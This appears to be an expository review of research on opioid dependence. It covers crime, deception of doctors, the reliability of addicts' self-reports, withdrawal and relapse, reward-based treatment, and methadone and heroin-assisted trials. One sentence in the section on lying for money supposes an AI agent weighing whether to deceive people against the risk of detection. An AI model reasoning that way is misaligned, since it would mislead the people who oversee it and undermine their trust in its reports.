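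Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime, summarises an official study of 132,909 people who started drug or alcohol treatment in England in 2012. In the previous two years, 35 per cent had committed a recorded offence. Only about a quarter of the people studied were in treatment for opiates. The figure for heroin users is probably higher, because DB Recovery Resources' *Impact of drug and alcohol treatment on reoffending* (2026) reports that people in treatment for opioids or crack were more likely to reoffend than people in treatment for other substances.

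People can commit many crimes without acquiring a record, so these figures do not show how many committed none. At the Baltimore rate of one arrest for every 165 crime-days, a man with 255 crime-days a year could expect about three arrests in two years. If the risk of arrest were similar elsewhere, few people committing crimes that often would keep a clean record for long. Dealers with trusted customers might, but most dependent people with no recent record are probably committing crimes much less often than the average man in the Baltimore study, or not at all.

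Dependent people who commit no crimes are not necessarily passive. The Oregon janitor who took heroin after work had a wage, and a day when he worked and bought heroin with his pay would not count as a crime-day. Crime-days therefore miss the effort of people who work, borrow or beg for the money, and the time that thieves and dealers spend finding a seller once they have the money.

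## Deception, concealment and prescription fraud

Confidence games and forgery made up 7.9 per cent of the Baltimore men's crime-days, but this figure leaves out most everyday deceit, which is not a crime. A man who tells his wife he lost the wages he spent on heroin, for example, commits no crime by lying. Dependent people may also hide their drug use to keep a job, a home or medical care, invent stories to get money or somewhere to sleep, or mislead a doctor to get the drug itself. Researchers know most about the deception of doctors because, unlike lies told within families, it can be traced in pharmacy records.

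### Hiding drug use

A worker who pays for heroin out of his wages has reason to hide it from his employer, since he would lose both the job and the drug if he were fired. Hiding it from relatives can matter just as much. Relatives housed and fed many of the Harlem heroin users, and a mother who learned that her grocery money was going to heroin might stop giving it. Parents may hide their drug use for fear of losing their children. In all these cases, hiding drug use also protects the supply, although a person may hide it simply out of shame.

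Drug users have a less obvious incentive to hide their use from clinicians, who are supposed to help them. *Are the self-stigma and perceived stigma of patients treated with methadone* reports on 73 French patients taking prescribed substitutes for opioids. Nearly a third said that a health professional had refused them care because of their addiction or its treatment, and a quarter had put off seeking care for fear of stigma. Only 75 of the 232 eligible patients returned the questionnaire, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Most described their relationship with their own general practitioner as good or moderate, so these problems probably came more from clinicians who did not know them.

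Patients in *Healthcare seeking among Swedish patients in opioid substitution treatment* gave similar reasons for avoiding healthcare. Adam, in his twenties, expected hospital staff to think he was trying to "score some drugs" if he came in with pain. This kind of concealment takes no effort or ingenuity. The patient stays at home while his wound or toothache gets worse, and an observer may attribute the neglect to indifference.

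### Lying for money and shelter

Lying to strangers carries little risk. The San Francisco men who exaggerated their homelessness when begging lost nothing if a passer-by did not believe them, because they could soon ask someone else.

Lying to a friend or relative can put future help at risk. Suppose a woman's sister lends her small sums worth $600 a year, and a false story about an electricity bill would bring in $40 today. If discovery would end the loans, a 5 per cent chance of it costs her $30 on average, so she gains by lying. At 10 per cent it costs $60, and she would do better to tell the truth or ask for less. Someone in withdrawal may hardly consider next year's loans, which makes the lie more tempting. An artificial agent whose reward depended on people not noticing its actions would face a similar trade-off.

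Users who depend on one another have reason to be fairly honest among themselves. Frank and Felix helped Max because he was still owed wages, and he would have lost their help if he had repeatedly lied about that money. But no one has measured how often dependent people lie to their families, or whether they do so more than other people who are short of money.

### Counting "doctor shoppers"

Doctor shopping means getting prescriptions for the same kind of drug from several doctors who do not know about one another. Patients may exaggerate or invent symptoms, and some people forge prescriptions. France monitors forged prescriptions through a national programme. People use these methods to get a drug of known strength, often at a lower price and with less risk of arrest than on the street.

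To estimate how common doctor shopping was, McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, analysed 146.1 million opioid prescriptions that American pharmacies filled in 2008. They took patients who had bought opioids in January or February and counted how many prescribers each used over the next ten months. They avoided a fixed cut-off, such as five doctors, because chance alone would put some ordinary patients above it and some doctor shoppers below it.

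Instead they assumed that patients belonged to a few hidden groups, each with its own average number of prescribers, λ. Within a group, the number varies from patient to patient according to the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of chance events. If π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the shares of patients in three groups, the probability that a patient uses n prescribers is

P(n) = π₁ · Pois(n; λ₁) + π₂ · Pois(n; λ₂) + π₃ · Pois(n; λ₃), where Pois(n; λ) = λⁿe^(−λ)/n!

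A formula that treated all patients as one group predicted that about 19,000 would use more than five prescribers, but 359,000 did. A version with three groups fitted the data closely. Patients in the largest group seldom needed another prescriber, those in the second typically used two to four, and those in the third averaged ten.

McDonald and Carlson could then estimate the size of the third group without deciding who was in it. For example, their data included 437 insured women born in 1972 who had used exactly seven prescribers. Under the model, each had a 47 per cent chance of belonging to the third group, so McDonald and Carlson counted 205 of them. Their national estimate was about 135,000 people, or 0.7 per cent of the patients. These people averaged 32 prescriptions from ten prescribers and bought 1.9 per cent of all opioid prescriptions that year, or 4 per cent by weight.

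Thirty-two prescriptions a year is about one every eleven days. Someone who obtains that many has to make appointments, travel and remember what each doctor knows, which is difficult to do while sedated all day. But McDonald and Carlson had no data on patients' diagnoses, and they describe their estimate as an approximate upper bound. A patient whose family doctor refers her to a surgeon, who refers her to a pain clinic, can have several prescribers without deceiving any of them. The records also missed people who used false names, which would make the estimate too low.

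*Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids* (Kaboré, Pagé and colleagues, 2021) reports a rate ten times as high in Quebec. Of 8,398 people starting long-term opioid treatment for pain, 609 had at least one episode of doctor shopping within a year. More than half of the 609 had only one episode, and 35 had six or more. The median age of the 609 was 60, and only 11 per cent had a recorded substance use disorder in the previous year, although doctors often miss the diagnosis.

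Some of the gap between the studies comes from definitions and some from whom the researchers counted.

| Study | Patients counted | What counted as doctor shopping | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Carlson, United States, 2008 | People who bought opioids early in the year | Belonging to the group that averaged ten prescribers | 0.7% |
| Kaboré and colleagues, Quebec, 2006–2017 | People on opioids for at least six months | Overlapping prescriptions from two or more prescribers, filled at three or more pharmacies | 7.2% |

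McDonald and Carlson cite an analysis of Massachusetts records in which changing only the definition changed the share of patients flagged. A threshold of three prescribers and three pharmacies in a year flagged 1.6 per cent of patients, while a threshold of five of each flagged 0.2 per cent.

Kaboré and colleagues acknowledge that people see several doctors for convenience, because a doctor or drug is unavailable, or because of price, but consider their definition strict enough to identify deliberate attempts to get large quantities. That is plausible for the 35 people with six or more episodes, but less so for the 337 with one, any of whom might have changed doctors or found a pharmacy out of stock. Even so, after adjustment for other differences, doctor shoppers had about five times the risk of an opioid overdose. This estimate is based on only 25 overdoses, four of them among doctor shoppers,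 so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 19 times.

### A spell of shopping, and a lenient doctor

People who doctor shop do not do it all the time. *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop* (Schneberk, Raffetto and colleagues, 2020) examined a tenth of California's prescription records for 2008 to 2015. About 1.3 per cent of patients had at some point used six or more prescribers within six months. On average, they did so for about a third of the time they were taking opioids. Their median daily dose during those periods was equivalent to 27 milligrams of morphine, compared with 17 at other times.

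During these spells patients still got 40 per cent of their opioids, measured by strength, from one main prescriber, and only 9 per cent from doctors who prescribed for them once. Another 9.7 per cent of patients received at least six prescriptions in six months without using so many doctors. Some of them were probably just as dependent but had a doctor who prescribed enough, so they didn't need to look for another.

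Some patients may also look for a doctor willing to prescribe instead of deceiving a reluctant one. Kaliner, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020*, identified 101 patients who had been registered with at least nine primary-care doctors. Each had been prescribed opioids by between 10 and 94 doctors, and one doctor had prescribed for 51 of the 101, far more overlap than chance would produce. The records do not show whether this doctor was careless, sympathetic or a specialist in difficult cases.

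### What monitoring databases changed

Prescription monitoring programmes are databases that show doctors and pharmacists which controlled drugs a patient has already received. By 2020 every American state except Missouri had one, according to *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities*, but few doctors consulted them until states made it compulsory. Kentucky was the first state to require all doctors to check before prescribing strong opioids, KGOU (2014) reported.

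In *Opioid Prescribing Behaviors* (2020), Strickler, Kreiner and colleagues tracked how often patients used five or more prescribers and five or more pharmacies within three months. Between 2010 and 2016 the rate fell by at least 62 per cent in all seven states with reliable data, and by 95 per cent in West Virginia. In Kentucky it dropped from 15.4 to 4.5 per 100,000 residents within two quarters of 2012, as the new law took effect.

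Kentucky's sudden drop is good evidence that compulsory checks worked there. The longer declines are harder to attribute to the checks, because doctors were also prescribing fewer opioids and the maker of OxyContin had changed the pills in 2010 to make them harder to misuse. Strickler and colleagues also cite an analysis that found no fall in West Virginia after its mandate, despite the state's large overall decline.

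The checks also reduced prescribing to honest patients. The American Economic Association's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Opioids* (2024) summarises a study in which Abby Alpert, Sarah Dykstra and Mireille Jacobson compared emergency patients in Kentucky with and without a worrying prescription history. Doctors prescribed less to both groups, although the database gave them no reason to refuse patients with a clean record. The researchers attribute nearly 70 per cent of the fall in prescribing to the trouble of looking patients up, and the rest to what doctors learned from the database.

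Australian results are more modest. Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation*, studied patients in Victoria who obtained monitored medicines, such as opioids and tranquillisers, from four or more prescribers within 90 days. For comparison, they used medicines that the state's prescription monitoring database did not cover, such as antidepressants. When doctors gained voluntary access to the database in April 2019, the rate of patients doing this fell 15.4 per cent below what it would otherwise have been. The rate did not immediately fall further when checks became compulsory a year later, though pandemic restrictions began at about the same time.

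Picco and colleagues also found that 96 per cent of the episodes were within a single clinic. The data would have missed some visits to other clinics, but a patient who sees whichever doctor is free at her usual practice is unlikely to be deceiving anyone. McDonald and Carlson similarly argue that colleagues in a group practice would have known the patient's history.

Doctor shopping can fall without a fall in drug seeking. Strickler and colleagues suggest that some people who had misused prescription opioids moved to heroin or illegally made fentanyl, and *Opioid deprescribing* cites research linking monitoring programmes to more heroin overdoses. People who switch to buying fentanyl on the street no longer have to deceive a doctor, but they still have to find money and a seller.

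### Do addicts lie?

Most of what researchers know about how dependent people live comes from those people's own accounts, and would be worthless if addicts always lied. Darke (1998), in *Self-report among injecting drug-users*, reviewed studies that compared such accounts with biological tests, criminal records and interviews with people who knew the user. He judged the accounts reliable enough to describe drug use and related problems. The Baltimore men's accounts of their arrests also mostly agreed with the official files.

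Bharat, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement between self-reported illicit drug use and biological samples*, combined 207 studies. Their measure of agreement, kappa, allows for the fact that two sources will sometimes match by luck. If p is the share of cases in which the person and the test agree, and c is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The combined kappa estimates were all above 0.79, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Self-reports were generally reliable in clinical trials and wherever an answer did not affect the person's work, legal position or treatment. Agreement was also better when researchers told people in advance that they would be tested.

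In *A follow-up study of heroin addicts (VEdeTTE2)*, 31 people reported whether they had used heroin and cocaine in the past 30 days, then gave a biological sample. Of the 18 who tested positive for heroin, 14 had admitted using it. Of the 21 who tested positive for cocaine, only nine had. Kappa was about 0.61 for heroin and 0.33 for cocaine. People who have joined a study of heroin addicts have little to gain by denying heroin use, but they may still want to hide cocaine use.

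Members of the public can be less candid about drug use than known drug users. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes a household survey in Chicago in which hair tests indicated considerably more recent cocaine and heroin use than residents had reported. *Validity of self-reported substance use*, an Iranian study of young people, found that only 39 per cent of those whose urine tested positive for opium in a research setting had admitted taking it. *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test* also found that many users in north-western Iran denied taking opium. In an earlier study, 93 per cent of users admitted it among Turkmen in the north, who use opium as a traditional medicine without stigma. The contrast suggests that people lie because of what others will think or do, rather than because opium has made them dishonest.

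Drug tests have faults as well. Connections' *Self-reported illicit drug use in research and considerations for the future* (2023) reports that most drugs remain detectable in urine, blood or saliva for only two or three days, and that half of the 207 studies used tests at high risk of error. A user may also honestly deny taking a drug that a dealer added without telling him. The paper also reports that people's answers about the past month matched the tests better than those about the past few days, perhaps because people find older drug use easier to admit.

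Users' explanations of their own behaviour deserve more caution than their reports of what they took. A urine test can show whether someone recently took heroin, but not whether he stole because he was ill or because he enjoyed the risk. Hser, in *Self-Reported Drug Use*, found strong support for using addicts' accounts to study how different parts of their histories relate to one another, but this does not establish that every date and number is right.

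### Pain that looks like drug seeking

Patients with badly treated pain and patients dependent on opioids may both ask for a particular drug by name, finish their tablets early and go to a second doctor when the first refuses to help. Some clinicians call this behaviour "pseudoaddiction" when pain is the cause, and expect it to stop once the patient gets enough relief. But stopping is weak evidence that pain was the cause, because a dependent patient might also stop looking for opioids once a doctor prescribed enough. A patient can also be both in pain and dependent.

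Peter Kreiner, who directed a centre on prescription monitoring programmes at Brandeis University, told KGOU that emergency doctors who relied on intuition to identify doctor shopping were wrong about a large proportion of patients.

Dassieu, Heino and colleagues (2021), in *They think you're trying to get the drug*, interviewed 22 Canadians with long-term pain, most of whom took prescribed opioids. Bettina, in her seventies, put her pills somewhere safe while moving house and could not find them. Every doctor she then asked for help treated her as an addict looking for drugs. George went to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain after surgery. The doctor found nothing wrong, accused him of looking for drugs and complained to his family doctor, who dropped him as a patient. Others stopped asking for opioids in hospital so that staff would trust them.

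Dassieu and colleagues mostly interviewed people who had already reported stigma or harm from news coverage of opioids, so their study shows how mislabelling affects patients but not how often it happens. Some participants defended themselves by insisting they were not like real addicts, a defence that does not help patients who are both dependent and in pain.

Those patients describe much the same treatment. In *Pain as a risk factor for substance use*, a group of drug users in British Columbia said hospital staff who knew about their addiction would see them last, even for a broken arm, and send them home with a mild painkiller. A woman interviewed for *Emergency department experiences of people who use drugs* had acute pain from complications of diabetes. She believed staff gave her only acetaminophen (paracetamol) because she lived in the Downtown Eastside, a poor part of Vancouver known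 for drug use.

Such refusals give patients a reason to conceal their drug use next time, and a doctor who discovers the concealment may take it as proof that addicts lie. Refusals can also lead people to buy drugs illegally. Picco and colleagues note that clinicians sometimes respond to a database alert by abruptly stopping a patient's medicine or dismissing the patient, and they cite evidence that abrupt stopping is associated with a move to illegal opioids, overdose and death.

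## Risk, relapse and response to incentives

A patient whose doctor abruptly stops an opioid prescription may be in withdrawal within days, and a street dealer is often the quickest source of relief. People in withdrawal take risks they would otherwise refuse. Gustavo, one of the New York opioid users in *As safe as possible*, said he had made many decisions while ill that he would not normally have made. In a survey of 814 people who injected drugs and regularly used opioids, 85 per cent had had withdrawal symptoms in the previous six months, and 35 per cent had had them at least weekly (HealthDay News, 2020).

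### The value of a later reward

Withdrawal may change choices by making later consequences count for less. Psychologists call this loss of value delay discounting. To measure it, they offer someone a smaller sum now or a larger one later and adjust the sums until the two seem equally attractive. The answers usually fit the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the later amount, D the delay in days, V its value today and k the person's discount rate. A higher k means less patience. In *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, opioid-dependent people had an average k of 0.084, compared with 0.045 for healthy people. At those rates, $100 due in thirty days is worth about $28 today to the dependent person and $43 to the healthy one. The difference may have existed before the drug use, since impatient people may be more likely to become dependent.

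Testing the same people in and out of withdrawal avoids this problem. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (Downey, Haynes and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 13 patients taking buprenorphine, a prescribed opioid. The patients made choices about money and heroin two hours after a dose, and again five days after one, when it had worn off. In withdrawal they discounted both more steeply, whether the later amount was worth $100, $3,000 or $10,000. Another 13 people dropped out because they used opioids or did not come back, so the result comes from the patients who coped best.

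In two larger studies, heroin users imagined being in withdrawal or having just taken heroin, then chose between heroin now and more of it 3 to 96 hours later. They were less patient when imagining withdrawal, but this only shows how they expected to behave. The evidence from smokers is weaker, as only four of the 11 human studies of nicotine deprivation that Downey and colleagues reviewed reported steeper discounting.

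A simpler explanation for the opioid results may be that heroin is worth more to someone who is ill from withdrawal, so she may prefer one bag tonight to three on Thursday without caring any less about the rest of her future. The patients' impatience about money does not rule this out, because they could use the money to buy heroin.

Discounting also explains why people risk infection better than it explains why they risk an overdose. Hepatitis C and HIV may take years to make an infected person ill, whereas someone who risks an overdose to end withdrawal could die within minutes.

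### Shared syringes and known fentanyl

A man in the Indian state of Manipur told interviewers for *Social-structural contexts of needle and syringe sharing behaviours* that a syringe cost only five rupees and that he could get one free from a drop-in centre. But in withdrawal he went straight to the dealer's spot and used whatever syringe was there, usually a used one, and realised what he had done only after taking the drug. A woman in *Experiences of women who inject Nyaope*, a study of users of a South African street drug, similarly said that in withdrawal you forget about sickness and remember afterwards. Both describe failing to think of the danger, rather than weighing it and deciding it was small.

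Kelly, in New York, caught hepatitis by sharing a syringe with a woman who had told her she was infected. They were far from any town and had only one syringe. A clean syringe would probably have protected Kelly. The man in Manipur could already get clean syringes for free, so his account is better evidence that withdrawal itself changes choices, although people may also blame withdrawal for things they regret.

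Some people plan for this loss of judgement. Andrew, another of the New York users, went out to steal before he became ill if he thought his seller might not be available the next day. He said people got arrested when they stole while ill, because they needed the goods too badly to give up when shop staff were watching them. Shauna also tried to raise her money early, because withdrawal drained her energy.

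Fentanyl is a more immediate risk. Aliyah checked her drugs with fentanyl test strips, but not really when she was in withdrawal. Others knew they were taking fentanyl. *The changing contribution of fentanyl use to non-fatal overdose* followed people who injected drugs in San Diego. At the first visit, 51 per cent had used fentanyl in the past six months, and 38.5 per cent of those who had used it had survived an overdose in that time. By the sixth visit, 62 per cent were using it.

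These figures are weaker evidence of indifference to danger than they might seem. The share using only other opioids fell from 40 to 5.5 per cent, probably in part because heroin was disappearing from the market, and the share using no opioids rose from 9 to 32 per cent. The share of fentanyl users who overdosed also halved, to 19 per cent. Users may have become more careful or more tolerant, or those at greatest risk may have died or left the study.

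### Relapse after withdrawal has ended

Withdrawal from heroin or methadone is usually over within a week or two, but relapse, a return to drug use after a period without it, often comes much later. Escaping withdrawal therefore cannot be the only reason dependent people take opioids.

Experimenters have identified several triggers of relapse in rats. In the early 1980s Harriet de Wit and Jane Stewart taught rats to press a lever for a drug, then cut off the supply until the rats stopped pressing. A small free injection of the drug started them pressing again, although the lever still delivered nothing. If the rats had wanted only relief, the free dose should have made them press less. Later experimenters also restarted the pressing by stressing the rats, presenting a light or sound that had accompanied the drug, or returning the rats to the chamber where they had learned to press.

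People report similar triggers. A former heroin user may relapse after passing the corner where he used to buy, quarrelling with his brother, or accepting one dose from a friend, even if he has had no physical withdrawal for months. Poor sleep and low mood can last much longer than acute withdrawal, however, so relief may still be part of the motive.

*Drug use among people in prison* (Favril, Strang and Fazel, 2025) reports surveys in which 50 to 60 per cent of people who had used drugs before prison stopped using them while imprisoned. Some said they had chosen to stop, so a lack of drugs was not the only reason. After release, many resumed at about their earlier level. Most went back to places where drug use was common, with poor housing and little access to services.

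### Deaths after release

In *Rates and causes of death after release from incarceration* (2024), Borschmann and Kinner pooled records of 1.47 million people released in eight countries. They left out the day of release because some prisons had recorded deaths in custody as releases. Over the other six days of the first week, people died at a rate of 1,612 per 100,000 person-years, or about 26 deaths per 100,000 people. The rate was more than twice that between the ninth and twelfth weeks.

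Poisoning by alcohol or other drugs was the largest cause of death in that week, at 657 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 146 over the whole follow-up. These rates cover everyone released, including people who never used drugs, so the risk to opioid-dependent people must be higher. Fentanyl has also raised the danger. *Opioid Overdose Deaths Among Formerly Incarcerated Persons and the General Population* (Ranapurwala, Figgatt and colleagues, 2022) found that in North Carolina in 2016–18, people in their first two weeks after release died from synthetic opioids at about 50 times the rate of the state's population.

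Roberts, Strang and Copeland (2026), in *Characteristics of deaths due to drug‐related causes*, examined 597 drug deaths in the United Kingdom within a month of release from prison. Coroners recorded the timing of 309, and 140 of those happened on the day of release or the day after. Opioids contributed to 91 per cent of all 597 deaths. A man who died of a heroin overdose on his second day out had found the drug within hours of leaving prison, where he had been given food and a bed.

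Such deaths are weak evidence of recklessness, because the man may have taken a dose he had taken safely before prison lowered his tolerance. Favril and colleagues report that methadone or buprenorphine treatment in prison cut drug-related deaths in the first four weeks after release by about 80 per cent. Treatment both preserves tolerance and reduces the need to look for heroin, so this result does not show how much each effect contributes.

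### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

Relapse is common, but most American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam avoided it. Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St Louis, led interviews with about 900 Army enlisted men who had left Vietnam in September 1971. Nearly half of those in her general sample had tried narcotics there, and about a fifth had become addicted. Of the men addicted in Vietnam, about 5 per cent became addicted again in their first year home, and 12 per cent within three years.

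Robins thought that leaving the place and the people they associated with heroin could not fully explain why so few of the men became dependent again. About half of the formerly addicted men used heroin again in the United States, so they could get it, and most of those who used it did not become dependent again.

The men also differed from most people who enter treatment. They had typically used heroin for months instead of years, and many had smoked it because it was cheap and pure. The Army tested their urine before they left and kept anyone who tested positive behind for detoxification, which gave users a strong reason to stop a few days before their flight. The follow-up shows that dependence can end quickly when circumstances change, but it is weak evidence about people who have injected for twenty years in the same neighborhood.

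### Cocaine or five dollars

Carl Hart and colleagues at Columbia University recruited regular crack cocaine smokers who were not seeking treatment and housed them on a hospital ward. Each morning a nurse lit a pipe for each participant, who smoked a sample dose blindfolded so that he could not see its size. Later that day he could repeatedly choose between another dose of the same size and $5, in cash or as a shop voucher.

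Participants usually kept smoking when the dose was large but often took the $5 when it was small, and they gave up cocaine for cash more often than for vouchers. Hart told the *New York Times* in 2013 that in a later study, with methamphetamine as well as crack, he raised the offer to $20 and every participant chose the money. They knew they would not receive it until they left the hospital weeks later.

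These experiments count strongly against the belief that one taste of cocaine makes an addicted person unable to stop. They are less informative about giving up cocaine altogether, because participants could spend the money on crack after they left, and on the ward they had a bed, meals and no dealer waiting for payment.

### Paying for drug-free tests

Contingency management applies the same idea as a treatment. Patients give regular urine samples and receive a voucher, cash or a chance to win a prize whenever a sample is free of the drug. In a trial published in 1994 by Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 40 cocaine-dependent outpatients received counselling, and half could also earn vouchers for 12 weeks. The first clean sample was worth $2.50, and each consecutive one after that was worth $1.25 more than the last. Three in a row earned a $10 bonus, and a positive or missed test reset the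 next voucher to $2.50.

Patients took three tests a week, and a patient who passed all 36 earned $997.50 in vouchers. Each test passed in a row was worth more, up to $46.25 for the last, so a lapse cost more the longer the patient had abstained. In the voucher group, 75 per cent of patients stayed in treatment for 24 weeks, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The longest run without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6 weeks among the others.

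Researchers compare trials of rewards using d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Prendergast and colleagues (2006) combined 47 trials and found an average d of 0.42, so the average patient offered rewards did better than about two thirds of the comparison group. The average d was about 0.65 both in trials treating opiate use and in those treating cocaine use.

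The effect shrinks when payment stops. Benishek and colleagues (2014) reviewed trials that used prizes and found a d of 0.46 during treatment, 0.33 up to three months afterwards and about zero at six months. Ginley and colleagues (2021) did find a small benefit about six months after treatment. In 23 trials, the odds of abstinence at that point were 1.22 times as high for patients who had received rewards as for the others. If 30 per cent of the comparison group were abstinent, about 34 per cent of the rewarded group would be.

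If patients were responding to the reward, we would expect the effect to fade after the reward ended, just as most employees stop going to work when their wages stop. But many patients keep using drugs while the reward is available, and those who join a trial usually already want to cut down.

### The puzzle of choice

Some people who will give up a dose of cocaine for $5 keep using even when they risk losing a home or a marriage. Hanna Pickard, a philosopher, and Serge Ahmed, who studies drug use in rats, called this the puzzle of choice. In *Craving for drugs*, Pickard (2024) asks why people keep using drugs when the harms seem so much greater than the benefits. The voucher trials are hard to reconcile with the traditional answer, which is that their craving is irresistible.

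Part of the answer may be that the harm builds up from many small choices. Suppose a man would pay $100,000 to save his marriage, and each day's heroin use adds one chance in a thousand that his wife will leave him a year from now. Today's use then has an expected loss of $100. At the discount rate of 0.084 measured in opioid-dependent people, he values that loss at about $3 today. If the relief is worth $20 to him, he uses. Over a year he gets $7,300 worth of relief and accepts an expected loss of $36,500.

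A voucher depends only on that week's drug use, and patients know exactly how much they will lose if they lapse. Hart's participants chose money even though they had to wait weeks for it, which suggests that certainty matters as well as speed. Pickard suggests that small rewards may also work by making patients stop and think about the decision.

Another part of the answer is that some people have few other rewards. In early experiments, rats living alone in bare cages with unlimited cocaine took it instead of eating and drinking, and 90 per cent died within three weeks. When Ahmed gave rats a second lever that delivered sweetened water, about 90 per cent preferred the water, even after long histories of drug use. In Marco Venniro's experiments, nearly all rats chose the company of another rat over the drug. But when Ahmed's group delayed both the drug and the sweet water by about 40 seconds,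 rats shifted towards the drug, which takes longer to take effect.

People who lose a job or a family through drug use also lose some of their reasons to stop. A man whose wife has left, for example, has no marriage to protect, and heroin may be his most reliable comfort. Others use drugs to relieve low mood or distress, and they may benefit much more than an observer would think.

Pickard tests the idea that cravings are irresistible by imagining a drinker about to drink a glass of vodka. If a bartender he trusts tells him that the glass contains only poison, he will not drink it, however strong his craving. If the chance of poison is one in ten, some drinkers would take the risk and others would not. Many heroin users now face a similar risk because of fentanyl.

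Pickard accepts the objection that the drinker would probably find another bar, and considers whether a craving that keeps coming back is irresistible in the long run. Most of the formerly addicted soldiers in Robins's study did not become dependent again within three years, even though many tried heroin again. But they had gone home from a war, whereas most people leaving prison return to the conditions in which they used drugs before.

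## What people do when their supply is guaranteed

Maintenance treatment, the regular prescription of an opioid to replace street drugs, frees dependent people from having to find money and a seller for each day's opioids but leaves most of their lives unchanged, including their neighbourhood and the people around them. This makes it the closest thing researchers have to an experiment on secure supply, and it can help show how much of the hustle comes from needing the drug and how much from poverty or pride in the role.

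### A day on methadone and a day on prescribed heroin

A methadone patient swallows one dose a day. New patients usually take it in front of a nurse or pharmacist, and stable ones can take doses home. In Norway a take-home prescription can last two weeks, according to *Factors associated with changes in opioid analgesic prescribing after opioid agonist treatment*. A stable patient can therefore get opioids with one trip to the pharmacy a fortnight. The average dose in Norway was 91 milligrams in 2019, and 73 per cent of maintenance patients stay in treatment for at least a year.

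Heroin wears off too fast for that, so heroin-assisted treatment takes up much more of a patient's day. Switzerland introduced it in 1994, and eight countries now offer it. It is for people who have not been helped by ordinary treatment, which Swiss patients must have tried at least twice.

Eide, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluering av heroinassistert behandling i Norge*, describe the routine at Norway's two heroin clinics, in Oslo and Bergen. The Oslo clinic opens at 8.15. Staff check whether the patient is already intoxicated and test his breath for alcohol. He injects his own dose in one of five booths while they watch, stays for at least 20 minutes in case he overdoses, and has breakfast. The clinic closes to patients in the middle of the day, and he returns between two and four for a second dose. He takes home methadone or slow-release morphine for the night. Some patients take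 heroin tablets instead of injecting. The visits can take two hours a day, not counting travel.

The doses are large. Strang, Groshkova and colleagues (2015) report in *Heroin on trial* that a typical injection contains 150 to 250 milligrams of pure heroin. Because patients inject under supervision, they cannot easily sell a dose or save it for later.

### Methadone against a placebo and a waiting list

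Robert Newman and Walden Whitehill published a trial in 1979 in which 100 heroin users in Hong Kong took 60 milligrams of methadone a day for two weeks. Half then stayed on methadone, while the others' dose fell by a milligram a day until they were drinking only a placebo. Neither the patients nor the staff treating them knew who was in which group. After 32 weeks, 76 per cent of the methadone group and 10 per cent of the placebo group were still attending. The placebo group's conviction rate was more than twice the methadone group's. Both groups could see the same staff every day, so contact with staff does not explain the difference in attendance.

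In a 2006 trial in Baltimore, Robert Schwartz and colleagues recruited 319 heroin users from a waiting list for treatment. Some received daily methadone with almost no counselling for up to four months, and the others stayed on the list. The methadone group reported using less heroin, spending less on drugs and making less money from crime. Urine tests confirmed the difference in heroin use, but the income figures were only self-reported.

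### Heroin against methadone

The heroin trials had a narrower scope. Researchers offered participants either heroin or another course of conventional treatment, usually methadone. Apart from some of the German participants, these were people who had already tried ordinary treatment repeatedly and were still injecting. Strang and colleagues reviewed six trials of supervised injecting.

| Trial | People compared | Still in treatment, heroin and comparison group | Main result, heroin and comparison group |
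|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1998 | 51 | 93% and 92% | Still using street heroin: 22% and 67% |
| Netherlands, 2003 | 174 | 72% and 85% | Marked improvement in health or social life: 56% and 31% |
| Spain, 2006 | 62 | 74% and 68% | Days of street heroin use in the past 30: 8.3 and 16.9 |
| Germany, 2007 | 1,015 | 67% and 40% | Less drug use: 69% and 55% |
| Canada, 2009 | 226 | 88% and 54% | Less drug use or other illegal activity: 67% and 48% |
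| England, 2010 | 85 | 88% and 69% | At least half of urine tests clear of street heroin: 66% and 19% |

The German trial is the largest. *Heroin-assisted treatment for opioid dependence* (2007) reports that 67.2 per cent of its heroin patients stayed in treatment, against 40.0 per cent of the comparison group. When Strang and colleagues pooled four of the trials, heroin patients were 1.37 times as likely as comparison patients to stay in treatment, with a plausible range from 1.03 to 1.83.

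They left out the Dutch and Spanish trials because both promised the comparison group heroin once the trial ended. In the Netherlands, 85 per cent of that group stayed on methadone for the year, a higher share than stayed in the group given heroin. Germany's comparison group had no such promise, according to Strang and colleagues, and only 40 per cent stayed. The countries differed in other ways, and the promise had less effect in Spain, but the Dutch result suggests that people who had failed on methadone before would put up with it for a year to get heroin afterwards.

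The retention figures favour heroin for two other reasons that have little to do with the drug's effects. Smart (2018), in *Evidence on the Effectiveness of Heroin-Assisted Treatment*, notes that some people dropped out as soon as they learned they had been assigned methadone. Some trials also counted patients as retained if they were in any kind of treatment, so heroin patients who switched to methadone still counted, while methadone patients did not have the option of switching to heroin.

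Heroin was also more dangerous. Strang and colleagues list 177 serious adverse events in the German heroin group and 15 in the methadone group, though the German researchers thought heroin could have caused only 58 of them. Across the six trials, six people died in the heroin groups and ten in the oral methadone groups, too few to show which treatment carried the lower risk of death.

### Crime after the clinic opens

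Ten randomised trials in Europe and Canada, with 2,427 participants in total, measured crime. Crime fell significantly among the heroin patients in all ten, and in four it fell significantly further than in the comparison group, with a median odds ratio of 0.45.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 40 of 100 methadone patients committed an offence, the odds would be 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 0.45 gives odds of 0.30, so about 23 of 100 heroin patients would offend.

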